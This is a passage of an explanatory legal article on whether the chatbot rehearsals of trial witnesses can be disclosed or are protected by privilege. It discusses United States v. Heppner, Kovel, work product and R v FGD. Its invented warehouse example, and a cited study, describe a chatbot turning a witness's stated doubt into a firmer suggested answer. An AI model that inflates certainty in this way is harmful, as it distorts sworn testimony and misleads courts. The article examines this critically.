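# Privilege and disclosure of a witness's conversations with AI chatbots

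## How practising testimony with a chatbot creates evidence

People due to testify in a lawsuit or criminal trial have begun to practise with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. By default, these programs save a chat log of the user's messages (the prompts) and the program's answers (the outputs). Whether an opponent may read that log and question the witness about it is a new issue in the law of evidence and procedure. Much of the argument so far has taken place in the United States.

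Here, a rehearsal means any use of a chatbot to practise testimony. The witness might describe the events, ask what questions to expect from the other side's lawyer, have the chatbot play that lawyer, and then ask for better answers. *AI's Promising Role With Expert Testimony*, an article from Esquire Deposition Solutions, which sells deposition services, calls the role-play "AI shadowboxing" and lists it among the ways to prepare an expert witness.

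In this invented example, a warehouse employee saw a forklift hit a courier, who is now suing the warehouse company. The employee is on neither side of the suit (a non-party witness) and has to answer questions under oath in two weeks. He types to a chatbot: "The horn went and then the forklift hit him, I think. I was scanning labels and only looked up at the noise. What will the courier's lawyer ask me? Can you be the lawyer?" The chatbot lists some likely questions and asks the first one: "Did the horn sound before or after the impact?" He types: "Before, I think, but I could have it backwards." The chatbot drops the role, says the answer sounds hesitant, and suggests: "The horn sounded first. Then the forklift hit him." He replies: "Much better, I'll say that. The company's lawyer told me not to bring up the brake complaints unless somebody asks. What if they do?"

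The firmer wording is realistic. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested how language models change expressed certainty when rewriting texts whose meaning they should preserve. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the certainty than to lower it. Repeated rewriting increased the distortion. With medical texts, one Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty in 20% of examples after one rewrite and in 40% after five. Instructions to the model reduced the distortion but did not remove it. The paper covers scientific, news and medical information, so applying its findings to witness accounts is an inference. But the distortion could be greater when a witness asks for a better answer, because the witness hasn't asked the chatbot to preserve the meaning.

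### What an opponent could learn

If the courier's lawyer obtains the log, the first message provides an account of the accident in the employee's own words, with a date and time. Tyson & Mendes' *From Novelty to Evidence*, a law firm's guide for litigators, emphasizes that chats can establish what a person believed and when, often in terms that differ from later testimony.

The log also records the employee's doubt. If he testifies with certainty that the horn came first, the lawyer can confront him with the message in which he wrote that he might have it backwards. Using an earlier inconsistent statement to attack a witness's credibility is a form of impeachment. Cross-examiners use smaller inconsistencies too. In *When AI Enters the Prep Room*, a feature in the legal-technology magazine Peer to Peer (2026), Thomas warns that a witness who called something "likely" in one session and "certain"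 in another should expect questions about the difference. In the warehouse log, the certain version, worded by the chatbot, appears directly below the uncertain one.

The employee's last message does a different kind of damage because it discloses advice from the company's lawyer and mentions brake complaints that the courier's side may not know about. People do put such things into chatbots. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, which reports on a British survey that collected real conversations, describes a person who pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

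Prompts can also show what the user hoped for. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that, in a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, an expert retained by 3M's outside lawyers typed the instruction "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." His lawyer said he had not let ChatGPT form his opinions. That dispute concerned a written expert report, not a rehearsal, but a witness who types "make me sound sure" while practising testimony also creates a written record of what they wanted.

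A log can help the witness. If the employee ignores the suggestion and testifies that he thinks the horn came first, the log shows that he has told the same story, with the same doubt, from the start.

### Chatbot practice and practice in a lawyer's office

When a lawyer prepares a witness in person, usually nobody keeps a verbatim record, although the lawyer may take notes and some consultants film practice sessions. If the company's lawyer had asked the employee about the horn in person, the courier's lawyer could seek only their memories of the conversation and perhaps a page of notes, all covered by legal protections that courts have long recognised.

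A real rehearsal came to light in the English case *R v FGD* (2026), decided by the Court of Appeal. The complainant in a rape trial, challenged in cross-examination about where they had been at a particular time, went home and returned with screenshots from their cloud storage. The defence then asked for a full download of the complainant's phone. It contained two documents with a summary of the complainant's account and 24 cross-examination questions with suggested answers, under headings such as "On Consent and Capacity". The stated aim, in an introductory passage, was to show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant explained, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court". The defence did not accept that AI had written the text, but the appeal went ahead on the assumption that it had.

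The Court of Appeal contrasted these documents with ordinary witness training, which happens in private and without a full record, so nobody can find out exactly what the trainer suggested. Here, a jury could read everything the AI "coach" had provided. But the judges did not know what the complainant had typed to get those outputs, and without the prompts it is hard to tell which parts of a suggested answer came from the witness's memory.

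### Where the copies are

A rehearsal can leave copies of the conversation in the user's account, on the user's devices and on the provider's servers, and deleting one copy may not delete the others.

The witness's chatbot account is the obvious place to look for a record of the practice. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay in the account until the user deletes them or a workplace policy removes them. An uploaded file, such as a draft statement, can be stored separately in the account's library and remain there after the chat is gone. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default retention period of 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Google also collects transcripts and recordings of spoken Gemini Live sessions, so practising aloud makes little difference. ChatGPT also has a "memory", which carries details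 from one conversation to the next. OpenAI says that temporary chats neither create nor update memories, which implies that ordinary chats can.

The records left on a witness's own device vary with the software. Files uploaded through ChatGPT's Mac app go to the cloud and not to the computer's disk, according to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (Shahid and Imteaj, 2025) studied how investigators can identify and recover the traces that the Windows app leaves. A cautious witness might run a model on a home computer so that no outside company receives anything, but this can also leave a detailed record. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) found that LM Studio, a popular program for running models this way, writes each session to a file with every prompt and answer and the time of each. The file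 remains until the user deletes it, and an examiner has a good chance of recovering it even after that. Screenshots and pasted extracts add further copies, in email or on someone else's phone.

Providers hold copies that the user cannot see. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company clears a deleted chat from its storage systems within 30 days, but keeps chats that its automated systems flag for breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and de-identified data from users who allow training for up to five. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Some of the copies kept longest are detached from the user's account, which makes them less useful to an opponent looking for one witness. Legal duties can lengthen any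 of these periods. OpenAI, for example, had to explain to its users what a court order in its dispute with *The New York Times* meant for their data.

Most of these terms apply to consumer tools, which anyone can use under public terms of service. Enterprise tools run under a negotiated contract that limits what the provider may do with the data, but some data may still remain. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Activity logs may also exist. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Managing AI Data in Pretrial Discovery* points out that these logs record who used a tool and when.

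### How common the practice is

Nobody appears to have counted how many witnesses rehearse with chatbots. The nearest independent figure comes from a survey of 3,287 people by JUSTICE, a law reform organisation, and the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among 18-to-24-year-olds with a dispute and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Seventy-seven users shared conversations they had selected themselves. Some had asked what to expect from court and how to prepare, and one, whom a bailiff had contacted, wanted "a script for me to say on the phone". Most of the disputes were everyday ones, such as those over refunds, rent and dismissal, and many will never need a witness.

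Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of U.S. adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between.

Two surveys by companies with a commercial interest report much higher numbers for legal use, but neither measured rehearsal. Rev's *Survey*, from a transcription vendor, reports that 65% of Americans have used a chatbot for legal purposes and that nearly 23% of its respondents would use AI to prepare to represent themselves in court. KEYT's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution* carries a survey of 1,000 people by a law firm, Kolmogorov Law, in which 56% of AI users said they seek legal advice from chatbots and half did not know that an opponent can subpoena the conversations.

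There is less evidence about witnesses in particular. Esquire Deposition Solutions cites a November 2025 survey by the British training company Bond Solon in which 20% of responding expert witnesses had used AI tools, double the previous year's share. That figure covers any use, including report writing. Kanasky and Davis (2026), in *Witness AI Usage Is The Next Privilege Battle In Civil Litigation*, describe AI as "quietly entering civil litigation through a side door". The two, a trial consultant and an attorney, also discussed witnesses' use of AI on a podcast from Courtroom Sciences, a litigation consultancy with a commercial interest in witness preparation. Berman (2026) recounts an employment case in which a woman without a lawyer used ChatGPT during the questioning itself, which is different from rehearsing beforehand. The judges in *R v FGD* thought their case unlikely to be an isolated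 example. That seems right given how many people now use chatbots for other kinds of preparation, but the actual rate is unknown.

### The legal terms

The courier's lawyer would look for the log in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant information from the other and from outsiders. Lawyers can send written questions, request documents or take a deposition, in which a witness answers questions under oath before trial and a reporter records the testimony for possible later use. Tyson & Mendes advise lawyers to ask at depositions which AI tools a person used, when and for what purpose. Their model document request has the person search their chat history for phrases such as "how should I answer" and "what do I say".

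A witness or a party can resist such a demand by showing that the law protects the material. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It covers the conversation but not the facts discussed in it. The warehouse employee would have to answer a proper question about the brakes, even if the company could stop him from repeating what its lawyer told him about them.

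Work product is material that someone prepares for expected litigation, such as a lawyer's interview notes, and an opponent normally cannot demand it. Opinion work product, which shows mental impressions or legal theories, gets the strongest protection. Work product doesn't have to be a conversation with a lawyer, so it matters a good deal to self-represented parties.

Waiver is the loss of a protection through conduct, typically by disclosing the material to someone outside the protected circle. The employee would put the protection of the lawyer's advice at risk by repeating it to a friend in a bar, but probably not by writing it in a private notebook. A chatbot is like the notebook because the user is usually alone with it, but like the friend because an outside company receives the words. Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a human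 reviewer to see. Waiver also applies only to material that was protected in the first place. The lawyer's advice about the brakes may have been protected before the employee typed it, while his own first account of the accident may never have been.

Tyson & Mendes, apparently writing in January 2026, said that no privilege of any type covers chats with AI. In February 2026, two federal courts, one of them in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled on the same day about litigants' own chats and reached opposite results. Courts have remained divided, as The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports.

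### Preparing a witness and telling a witness what to say

American lawyers have wide freedom to prepare a witness. They can review documents, hold a mock cross-examination on the facts of the case and explain why a phrase will cause trouble. They may not urge the witness to say something false, and bar ethics opinions explain when help with wording crosses that line. Thomas describes a lawyer and a witness reading earlier testimony together so that the witness can learn to answer clearly while staying faithful to memory.

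English law allows much less witness preparation. Dechert, a law firm, explains that lawyers there may offer familiarisation, which covers how a court works and what giving evidence is like, but not coaching, which touches on the topics in dispute and the answers the witness might give. An English lawyer could tell the warehouse employee how cross-examination works but could not practise the question about the horn with him. The worry is that an honest witness's memory may drift towards a "stronger" version of events without the witness noticing, and that a dishonest witness may strengthen his account on purpose.

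In the invented exchange, the chatbot went from asking a question to suggesting an answer within a minute. The question, about the order of the horn and the impact, was ordinary preparation by American standards. The suggested answer is harder to defend, because the chatbot's only information about the accident was what the employee had typed, and he had typed that he might have it backwards. A lawyer who proposed the same sentence after hearing that doubt might have to justify it to a disciplinary body, but no bar rule applies to the chatbot.

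## Whether attorney-client privilege covers the chats

No bar rule governs chatbots, which affects secrecy as well as coaching. In federal courts, a person who claims attorney-client privilege must prove that the communication was between a client and a lawyer, that the client meant it to be confidential and kept it that way, and that its purpose was legal advice. Judges read these requirements narrowly because every successful claim keeps relevant evidence out of the case.

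In February 2026, a federal trial court in Manhattan applied these elements to a defendant's exchanges with Claude and held that the privilege did not cover them (*United States v. Heppner*). Judge Rakoff (2026) said he knew of no earlier case on the question. The exchanges were about defence strategy, not practice testimony, so applying his reasons to a rehearsal requires further argument.

### The facts of *Heppner*

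Bradley Heppner was an executive of several companies, including the publicly traded GWG Holdings. In October 2025 a grand jury indicted him for securities fraud and other offences, alleging that he had defrauded GWG's investors of more than $150 million. He pleaded not guilty. Before the indictment, when he had already received a grand jury subpoena and knew that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports outlining the factual and legal arguments he might make against the charges he expected.

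When FBI agents arrested him in early November, they searched his home under a warrant and took documents and electronic devices. His lawyers told the government that the seized material included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and claimed privilege over them. Prosecutors agreed to set the documents aside unread until the court ruled.

Heppner's lawyers argued that he had typed in information he had learned from them, made the documents in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff ruled for the government at a hearing on 10 February and gave written reasons a week later.

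### Rakoff's reasons on each element

*SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections*, an account of the case by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the government argued the documents met none of the three elements of attorney-client privilege. Rakoff found that they lacked at least two and perhaps all three.

Rakoff said the absence of a lawyer was enough to defeat the privilege claim. Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner did not claim that it was, and a discussion of legal issues between two non-lawyers is not privileged. Some commentators compare a chatbot with an online word processor, and Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a text privileged either. He also quoted *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay the law professor Robbins had published three months earlier, for the view that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting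 human relationship". For legal advice, that means a relationship with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline for breaking them.

On confidentiality, Rakoff relied mainly on Anthropic's privacy policy, in which the company told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's outputs, trained on them and might disclose them to others, including government authorities. He distinguished Heppner's documents from the confidential notes that a client writes for a meeting with a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party.

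Rakoff called the third element, the purpose of getting legal advice, perhaps "a closer call", because the lawyers said that Heppner had used Claude for the purpose of talking to them. But they had not directed him to use it, so Rakoff thought the question was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, and it did not matter that he later shared the outputs with his lawyers. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

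This is the least convincing part of the ruling, though the outcome did not depend on this element. Claude's disclaimer is poor evidence of what Heppner was trying to achieve, since people often write out a problem before they take it to a lawyer. The reasoning also makes the element almost impossible to meet for people who use Claude without their lawyers' direction, because Claude is not a lawyer and wanting advice from their actual lawyers doesn't count unless those lawyers asked for the session.

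Heppner did not make the material privileged by giving it to his lawyers afterwards. Under a long-standing rule, a document that is not privileged in the client's hands does not become privileged when the client gives it to a lawyer. Otherwise a client could hide any damaging paper by sending it to a law firm. If a witness prints a practice session and brings it to a meeting with counsel, the privilege can still cover what they say about the printout without covering the printout itself.

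Rakoff also rejected Heppner's claim under the separate work-product doctrine. In a footnote, he said that Heppner gave up any privilege in his lawyers' advice by typing it into Claude.

### Two rehearsals under the same reasoning

The invented accident can show how far these reasons apply to practice testimony. The courier suing the warehouse company has her own lawyer and will soon give a deposition. Suppose she is due to meet her lawyer on a Monday. On Sunday she describes the accident to a chatbot, has it question her as the company's lawyer would, and asks it to list the questions she struggled with so she can take the list to the meeting.

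Suppose instead that the witness has the chatbot cross-examine her the night before the deposition until her answers sound better. She hasn't told her lawyer and doesn't plan to.

Under Rakoff's reasoning, neither session is privileged, because neither is a communication with a lawyer. If the courier used a consumer tool with terms like those in *Heppner*, both sessions also lack the confidentiality that privilege requires. Whether the purpose of the Sunday session was to obtain legal advice is a closer question, as it was for Heppner's reports. The night-before session has a weaker claim than his reports, because the courier is not seeking advice from her lawyer.

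The result may seem odd to the courier, because the conversation would ordinarily have been privileged if her lawyer had asked the same practice questions in the office. The privilege depends heavily on whom a person is talking to, even when the words are identical.

### Non-lawyers who help a client consult a lawyer

Attorney-client privilege can cover conversations that include someone besides the client and lawyer. A client who speaks only Farsi needs an interpreter, for example, and a lawyer may need an accountant to explain a set of accounts. The leading case is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, extended the privilege to communications with an accountant. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) quotes the test from Judge Henry Friendly's opinion, which requires the outsider to be "necessary,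 or at least highly useful" for effective consultation between client and lawyer.

Later courts have often applied the test strictly. In *Cavallaro v. United States* (2002), the First Circuit required the outsider's involvement to be nearly indispensable or to serve some specialised purpose, and said that convenience was not enough. In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the Second Circuit refused to extend the privilege to communications with an investment banker merely because they had significantly assisted the legal advice or later proved important. But in 2020 the same court found that the privilege covered communications that included a consulting firm, because the firm was essential for interpreting large amounts of data.

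Rakoff left open an argument for privilege under *Kovel*. He wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent, but those facts were not before him. Bloomberg Government's *Client's AI Chats Aren't Privileged*, published the same month, notes that Rakoff also did not specifically address documents that a lawyer creates with AI, or a client's use of a secure enterprise platform.

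A lawyer's instruction would help the courier's privilege claim, though how much would depend on what the lawyer did with the session. If the lawyer tells her to practise on the firm's own enterprise tool and send in the log, then reads it to decide what advice she needs, the chatbot's role is close to that of a consultant who gathers information for the lawyer. If the lawyer only suggests practising with ChatGPT and never looks at the result, it is harder to explain how the session helped the lawyer advise her. Rakoff didn't say that a lawyer's direction would solve the confidentiality problem, so a directed session on a consumer tool might still not be privileged.

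Rakoff's remark seems to conflict with his view that no trusting relationship can exist between a user and Claude. The two are consistent if the relationship that counts is the one between client and lawyer, and the chatbot only assists it. Robbins reads *Kovel* this way and thinks that ordinary rules already apply when AI assists counsel. But he also defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else, and a chatbot could not be the "agent" in Rakoff's remark under that definition.

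### Necessity, whoever starts the exchange

Roth and Wexler, law professors at Berkeley and Columbia, argue that Rakoff and many commentators emphasize the wrong question. On their reading of the cases, the test is whether an exchange with a non-lawyer was necessary to obtain legal services from a lawyer, and it has never mattered whether the lawyer or the client arranged the exchange.

Their best evidence comes from *Kovel* itself. Friendly saw no significant difference between a lawyer who sends a client to an interpreter and a client who brings one along, and he wrote that either the lawyer or the client could hire the accountant. In the 2020 ruling, the client had retained the consulting firm. In *Farahmand v. Jamshidi* (2005), a federal court in Washington upheld privilege for notes that a client had written in Farsi to help him communicate with his lawyer, even though his son-in-law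 interpreted when the client and lawyer discussed them.

If this is right, Rakoff should not have treated the lack of direction as decisive. A client could try to prove that she used a chatbot to organise information for her lawyer, or to put an idea into words the lawyer would understand, and that she reasonably thought this necessary. The lawyer could support her with a sworn statement. Roth and Wexler would also let a client argue that an overburdened lawyer, such as a public defender, lacked the time to do enough research.

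The argument about lack of time goes further than the precedents. The standard cases concern a lawyer who lacks a skill, such as accounting or knowledge of a language. Roth and Wexler acknowledge this but argue that the difference is one of degree, since a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned the skill. A court that follows *Cavallaro* could reply that almost any help saves a lawyer time, so the exception would cover the "mere convenience" that the First Circuit excluded.

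The Sunday session could pass the necessity test, but the courier would need evidence that she needed help describing the accident to her lawyer. If she can describe it well on her own, the chatbot was useful but not necessary. Her claim would be stronger if an injury had affected her memory, or if she had struggled to put a confusing series of events in order. Even then, the account and list she prepared for the meeting would be easier to defend than an hour of mock cross-examination. The night-before session would fail because it didn't help her lawyer advise her.

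Roth and Wexler don't claim that their test protects every client who asks a chatbot for legal advice or a second opinion. They concede that Heppner might have lost under it too, because a fuller record could have shown that he did not need Claude to get legal services. They criticize the ruling for depriving him of the chance to prove that he did need it.

### A chatbot as a notepad

Other critics think the necessity test is the wrong place to start, because it was made for people. Guo (2026), in a Harvard Law Review blog essay titled *United States v. Heppner*, treats a chatbot as a tool. As Roth and Wexler summarise her argument, a client who uses one confidentially to prepare for a talk with a lawyer is doing the same thing as a client who writes on a notepad. She cites cases in which courts applied the privilege to notes for a lawyer in Google Docs and Google Slides without asking whether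 the software was necessary.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that makes AI for courts, reach a similar position. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026), which defends Rakoff's ruling, describes their argument. McCormack and Klapper say that Rakoff treated Claude as a human conversation partner. They think a court should first decide whether the information was privileged before it went into the software, and then whether using the software waived the privilege. A person who receives privileged information can testify about it, be forced to produce it or choose to reveal it, and McCormack and Klapper say that Claude creates none of these risks. Quinn Emanuel's *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026) takes the same general approach, but the firm represented Heppner, so it is not a neutral commentator.

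Rakoff and Guo agree more about the law than their conclusions suggest. Rakoff's comparison with confidential notes implies that a client's notes for a lawyer can be privileged. They disagree about whether typing to a chatbot is more like writing something down or telling someone.

Each description fits part of a rehearsal. The courier types her account of the accident much as she would write it on a notepad. But the chatbot can also generate follow-up questions and better answers, which a notepad can't. In the warehouse employee's session, the chatbot produced the sentence "The horn sounded first", which was firmer than anything he had typed. The notepad comparison is therefore stronger for the prompts than for the outputs. A court could in principle protect the prompts and not the outputs, but the outputs often reveal what the prompts contained.

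Roth and Wexler reject the comparison for reasons of this kind, as do Langan and colleagues, although the two papers disagree about *Heppner*. Roth and Wexler point out that clients use chatbots to gain expertise as well as to record their own thoughts. If a client had to prove only confidentiality and a legal purpose, the privilege would cover even entirely unnecessary prompts, and conversations with a chatbot would get more protection than conversations with a human expert. They suggest that chatbots, like legal research services such as Westlaw, may belong somewhere between Google Docs and a human consultant, and that a client might then have to show something less than necessity. Langan and colleagues emphasise that chatbots generate new conversational replies and that some retain information between sessions, so those chatbots may be able to reveal what a user told them.

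The notepad theory is the courier's best argument for the Sunday session. She was preparing for a meeting with her lawyer, and under the theory she wouldn't have to prove that she needed the chatbot if she kept the session confidential. The theory helps her little with the night-before session, because notes that a person makes only for her own use are not a communication with a lawyer, whatever she writes them on.

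Attorney-client privilege attaches to particular communications and does not follow the information wherever the client repeats it. Roth and Wexler give the example of a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank and writes the same thing in his diary the following night. The conversation remains privileged, but investigators with a warrant can read the diary. This distinction is a serious problem for McCormack and Klapper's approach, which begins with whether the information was privileged. It also makes it misleading to discuss *Heppner* mainly as a case about waiver, as Langan and colleagues do, because Rakoff's main holding was that the exchanges were never privileged.

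### Requiring a human professional

Robbins also calls AI a tool, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that a calculator can do an accountant's sums, yet nobody proposes a calculator privilege. He argues that the law protects certain relationships, and that doing the same work as a lawyer is not enough to create one. A lawyer has an enforceable duty to keep secrets, whereas a chatbot company's promise of privacy is a contract term the company can change.

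The involvement of a human professional matters for testimony because a lawyer who rehearses a witness in private is accountable under the bar rules for what happens in the rehearsal. A privilege for chats would keep a chatbot's suggestions secret without that safeguard.

Robbins compares chats with diaries, which are not privileged merely because they are private. That comparison is enough to show that the night-before session is not privileged. It is weaker for the Sunday session, where the courier is preparing something for a lawyer, who does owe her duties. To exclude that session, Robbins needs his narrow reading of *Kovel*, under which the outsider must be an agent who enables the lawyer to give advice. The passages that Roth and Wexler quote weigh against requiring the lawyer to choose the outsider, but they are consistent with a strict view of what is necessary.

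The disagreement therefore matters most when a witness uses the chats to prepare to talk to a lawyer. Critics of *Heppner* want wider protection for chats in general, but none of these theories offers much protection to a witness who practises only to do better on the stand.

### A broader test in California

Rakoff applied federal common law, but many injury suits, including one like the courier's, would normally depend on state privilege law. California's is set by statute, and Ward (2026), in *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, argues that the statute's wording is more generous than the federal cases.

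Under section 952 of California's Evidence Code, the privilege can survive disclosure to people who are "reasonably necessary" for passing information to the lawyer or for achieving the purpose of the consultation. Ward contrasts this with the "nearly indispensable" standard in some federal cases. California courts have applied the section to interpreters and to relatives who help vulnerable clients. If a communication has more than one purpose, its main purpose determines whether the privilege applies. It also matters under the section whether the client knew they were disclosing the information to outsiders, which may help someone who never read the chatbot's terms.

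The Sunday session fits this test fairly well. Ward thinks the claim to privilege is strongest when a client uses AI to organise facts or draft questions for counsel, especially at counsel's request. The courier's list of difficult questions is close to Ward's examples. An opponent could argue that the mock cross-examination was mainly for practice and that the meeting was an afterthought.

Ward writes for lawyers who want to protect these chats, but he considers the privilege claim weak where a client who already has a lawyer uses a consumer chatbot as a substitute for legal advice. Where the outputs contain new advice and counsel was not involved, he expects courts to treat the session much like a Google search, which is ordinarily not privileged. That would weaken the privilege claim for the night-before session, even in California. As of May 2026, no California appeals court had squarely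 decided the question.

### Rulings since *Heppner*

The courts that have protected litigants' chats have mostly relied on the work-product doctrine, not attorney-client privilege. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) explains that the judge in *Warner v. Gilbarco* did not address attorney-client privilege, although that Michigan ruling, issued the same day as Rakoff's decision at the hearing, is often cited as the opposite of his. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026), a law firm's guide from late October, likewise says that the protective rulings concern work product, and that trial courts have made most of the decisions so far. As a trial court decision, *Heppner* is persuasive authority but does not bind other judges. Rakoff declined to follow an earlier work-product ruling from his own district because it did not bind him.

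*United States v. Zhuo*, a criminal case in the Northern District of New York, may weaken the argument that privilege covers AI use directed by counsel, a possibility Rakoff left open. Damien Charlotin's public database of rulings on the disclosure of AI use lists a decision of 2 April 2026, identifies the AI user as a lawyer, and gives the outcome as "Court suggested associated legal advice is not covered by privilege". But the entry omits the judge's reasons, and "suggested" may describe a passing comment. The entry may also be wrong about who used the AI, since the database lists Heppner as self-represented although he had lawyers. *Zhuo* is therefore not enough to justify advising a witness that a lawyer's involvement makes no difference.

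In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, also in Charlotin's database, a self-represented plaintiff admitted that she was consulting ChatGPT while answering questions at her deposition. When asked whether she was typing information into it, she refused to answer and claimed attorney-client privilege. The court rejected the claim in April 2026 because she had no attorney. The same objection would apply to a self-represented party who rehearsed with a chatbot before testifying. Without a lawyer, that party can't rely on the necessity test or the notepad theory, so any protection has to come from the work-product rules.

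In June 2026, in *United States v. Kim*, the federal court in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant requiring OpenAI to hand over a defendant's ChatGPT prompts. The defendant had argued that the prompts were connected with communications with counsel. The refusal doesn't establish that the prompts lacked privilege. According to Roth and Wexler, courts regularly reject privilege objections made before a warrant for stored communications is carried out, because privilege limits what investigators may examine after the seizure but doesn't prevent the seizure.

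*Are Your Conversations With Claude Discoverable?*, an early November 2026 article from the law firm Baker Botts, observes that judges are applying established doctrines to AI rather than creating special rules for it. Some people think judges should create special rules.

### The call for an "AI privilege"

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had been thinking about the need for "something like 'AI privilege'". In his view, talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Such a privilege could avoid the main obstacle in *Heppner*, because a user would no longer have to connect the chat with a human lawyer. It could cover both of the courier's sessions, depending on how a court or legislature defined it.

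The argument for a privilege is that people tell chatbots about problems they need help with, and many of them can't afford a professional. Fear of disclosure might make them leave out the most important facts. Robbins accepts that this concern is real, particularly for people seeking mental health support, but doubts that a privilege would do enough good to justify the lost evidence.

Robbins compares the proposed AI privilege with the psychotherapist privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Jaffee v. Redmond*. When the Court decided that case, every state already had some form of privilege for conversations with psychotherapists, and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. The Court refused to create a privilege for academic peer review in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC*, where the showing was weaker. When Robbins wrote in November 2025, no statute defined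 an AI privilege. He found no empirical evidence that one was necessary, and people were already confiding in chatbots without it.

The law-firm survey also suggests that many users are not deterred by the risk of disclosure, since half of AI users did not know that an opponent could subpoena their chats. The firm had a commercial interest, however. If publicity about *Heppner* makes users more cautious, the argument for a privilege will become stronger.

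Robbins also expects a privilege to be hard to limit. One conversation can move from law to business to personal worries, so judges would have to sort through a very large amount of mixed material. A "legal mode" in the software would invite people to label ordinary conversations as legal, and parties could pass damaging documents through a chatbot to hide them. He thinks AI companies would benefit too, since the privilege could keep regulators from examining how their systems behave. Altman's proposal would therefore serve his own company, which is a reason to scrutinise it but does not make it wrong.

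Instead, Robbins proposes that legislatures limit what providers can keep and share in sensitive settings, and that judges control disclosure case by case. A judge could read a log in private, remove irrelevant passages or restrict who sees the rest. In the courier's case, this might keep her medical worries from the other side while still letting its lawyer see an answer the chatbot had written for her.

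Roth and Wexler are less opposed to a new privilege in principle. They note that any federal district judge could create one if the judge concluded that it served interests important enough to outweigh the need for the evidence, and that many state judges have a similar power. But they want courts to apply the existing doctrines properly first and, if they then decide to change the law, to say so openly.

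A broad AI privilege could keep a jury from learning that testimony was rehearsed, a drawback that the general debate tends to miss. If such a privilege had covered the documents in *R v FGD*, the English rape case, and the complainant had relied on it, the jury would have heard the testimony without knowing that the suggested answers existed.

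## Whether the chats count as work product

Because no AI privilege is in force, a witness who wants to keep a chat log from the other side will often have to rely on the work-product doctrine, which does not require a communication with a lawyer. The doctrine could help the courier withhold her practice session from the night before her deposition, which attorney-client privilege did almost nothing to protect. But judges disagree about whether a lawyer must have had some part in the preparation, and the courier's lawyer had no part in hers.

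### The federal rule and its origins

In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protects documents and other tangible things prepared "in anticipation of litigation or for trial by or for another party or its ...". "Another party" means the side resisting the demand, which must prove that the document meets this test. Representatives include attorneys, consultants, insurers and agents.

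A chat log is a document, and practising for a scheduled deposition is plainly preparation for litigation. The status of earlier conversations is less certain. As Roth and Wexler note, the work-product doctrine does not cover documents that people create for ordinary business purposes, or when a lawsuit is only speculative. If the warehouse's safety manager had ChatGPT draft a routine accident report on the afternoon of the collision, the company might have to hand over that log even though a lawsuit followed.

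The Supreme Court established the work-product doctrine in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). A lawyer for the owners of a sunken tugboat had interviewed the surviving crew, and the Court held that he did not have to hand over their statements or his recollections just because the other side wanted them. It reasoned that a lawyer needs to work "with a certain degree of privacy". In *United States v. Nobles* (1975), which concerned a defence investigator's report, the Court applied the doctrine to criminal cases and wrote that at its core it "shelters the mental processes of the attorney". Both decisions emphasise lawyers, but the civil rule, which dates from 1970, also names the party, and much of the present dispute about chatbots comes from that difference.

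An opponent can obtain ordinary work product, also called fact work product, by showing that they have a "substantial need" for it and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without "undue hardship". Opinion work product has almost absolute protection. It consists of the "mental impressions, conclusions, opinions, or legal theories of a party's attorney or other ..." about the lawsuit.

That last phrase does not include the party herself. The courier's worries about her own case are mental impressions in the everyday sense, but she is neither her own attorney nor her own representative. Roth and Wexler accept that in civil cases a represented party's own material gets only the weaker protection. Courts disagree about whether people without lawyers get the stronger protection, but some have granted it. In 1988, for example, a federal court in Manhattan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff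 produce notes that a lawyer could have withheld, because such a plaintiff "is entitled to no less protection".

### *Heppner* and the requirement of a lawyer

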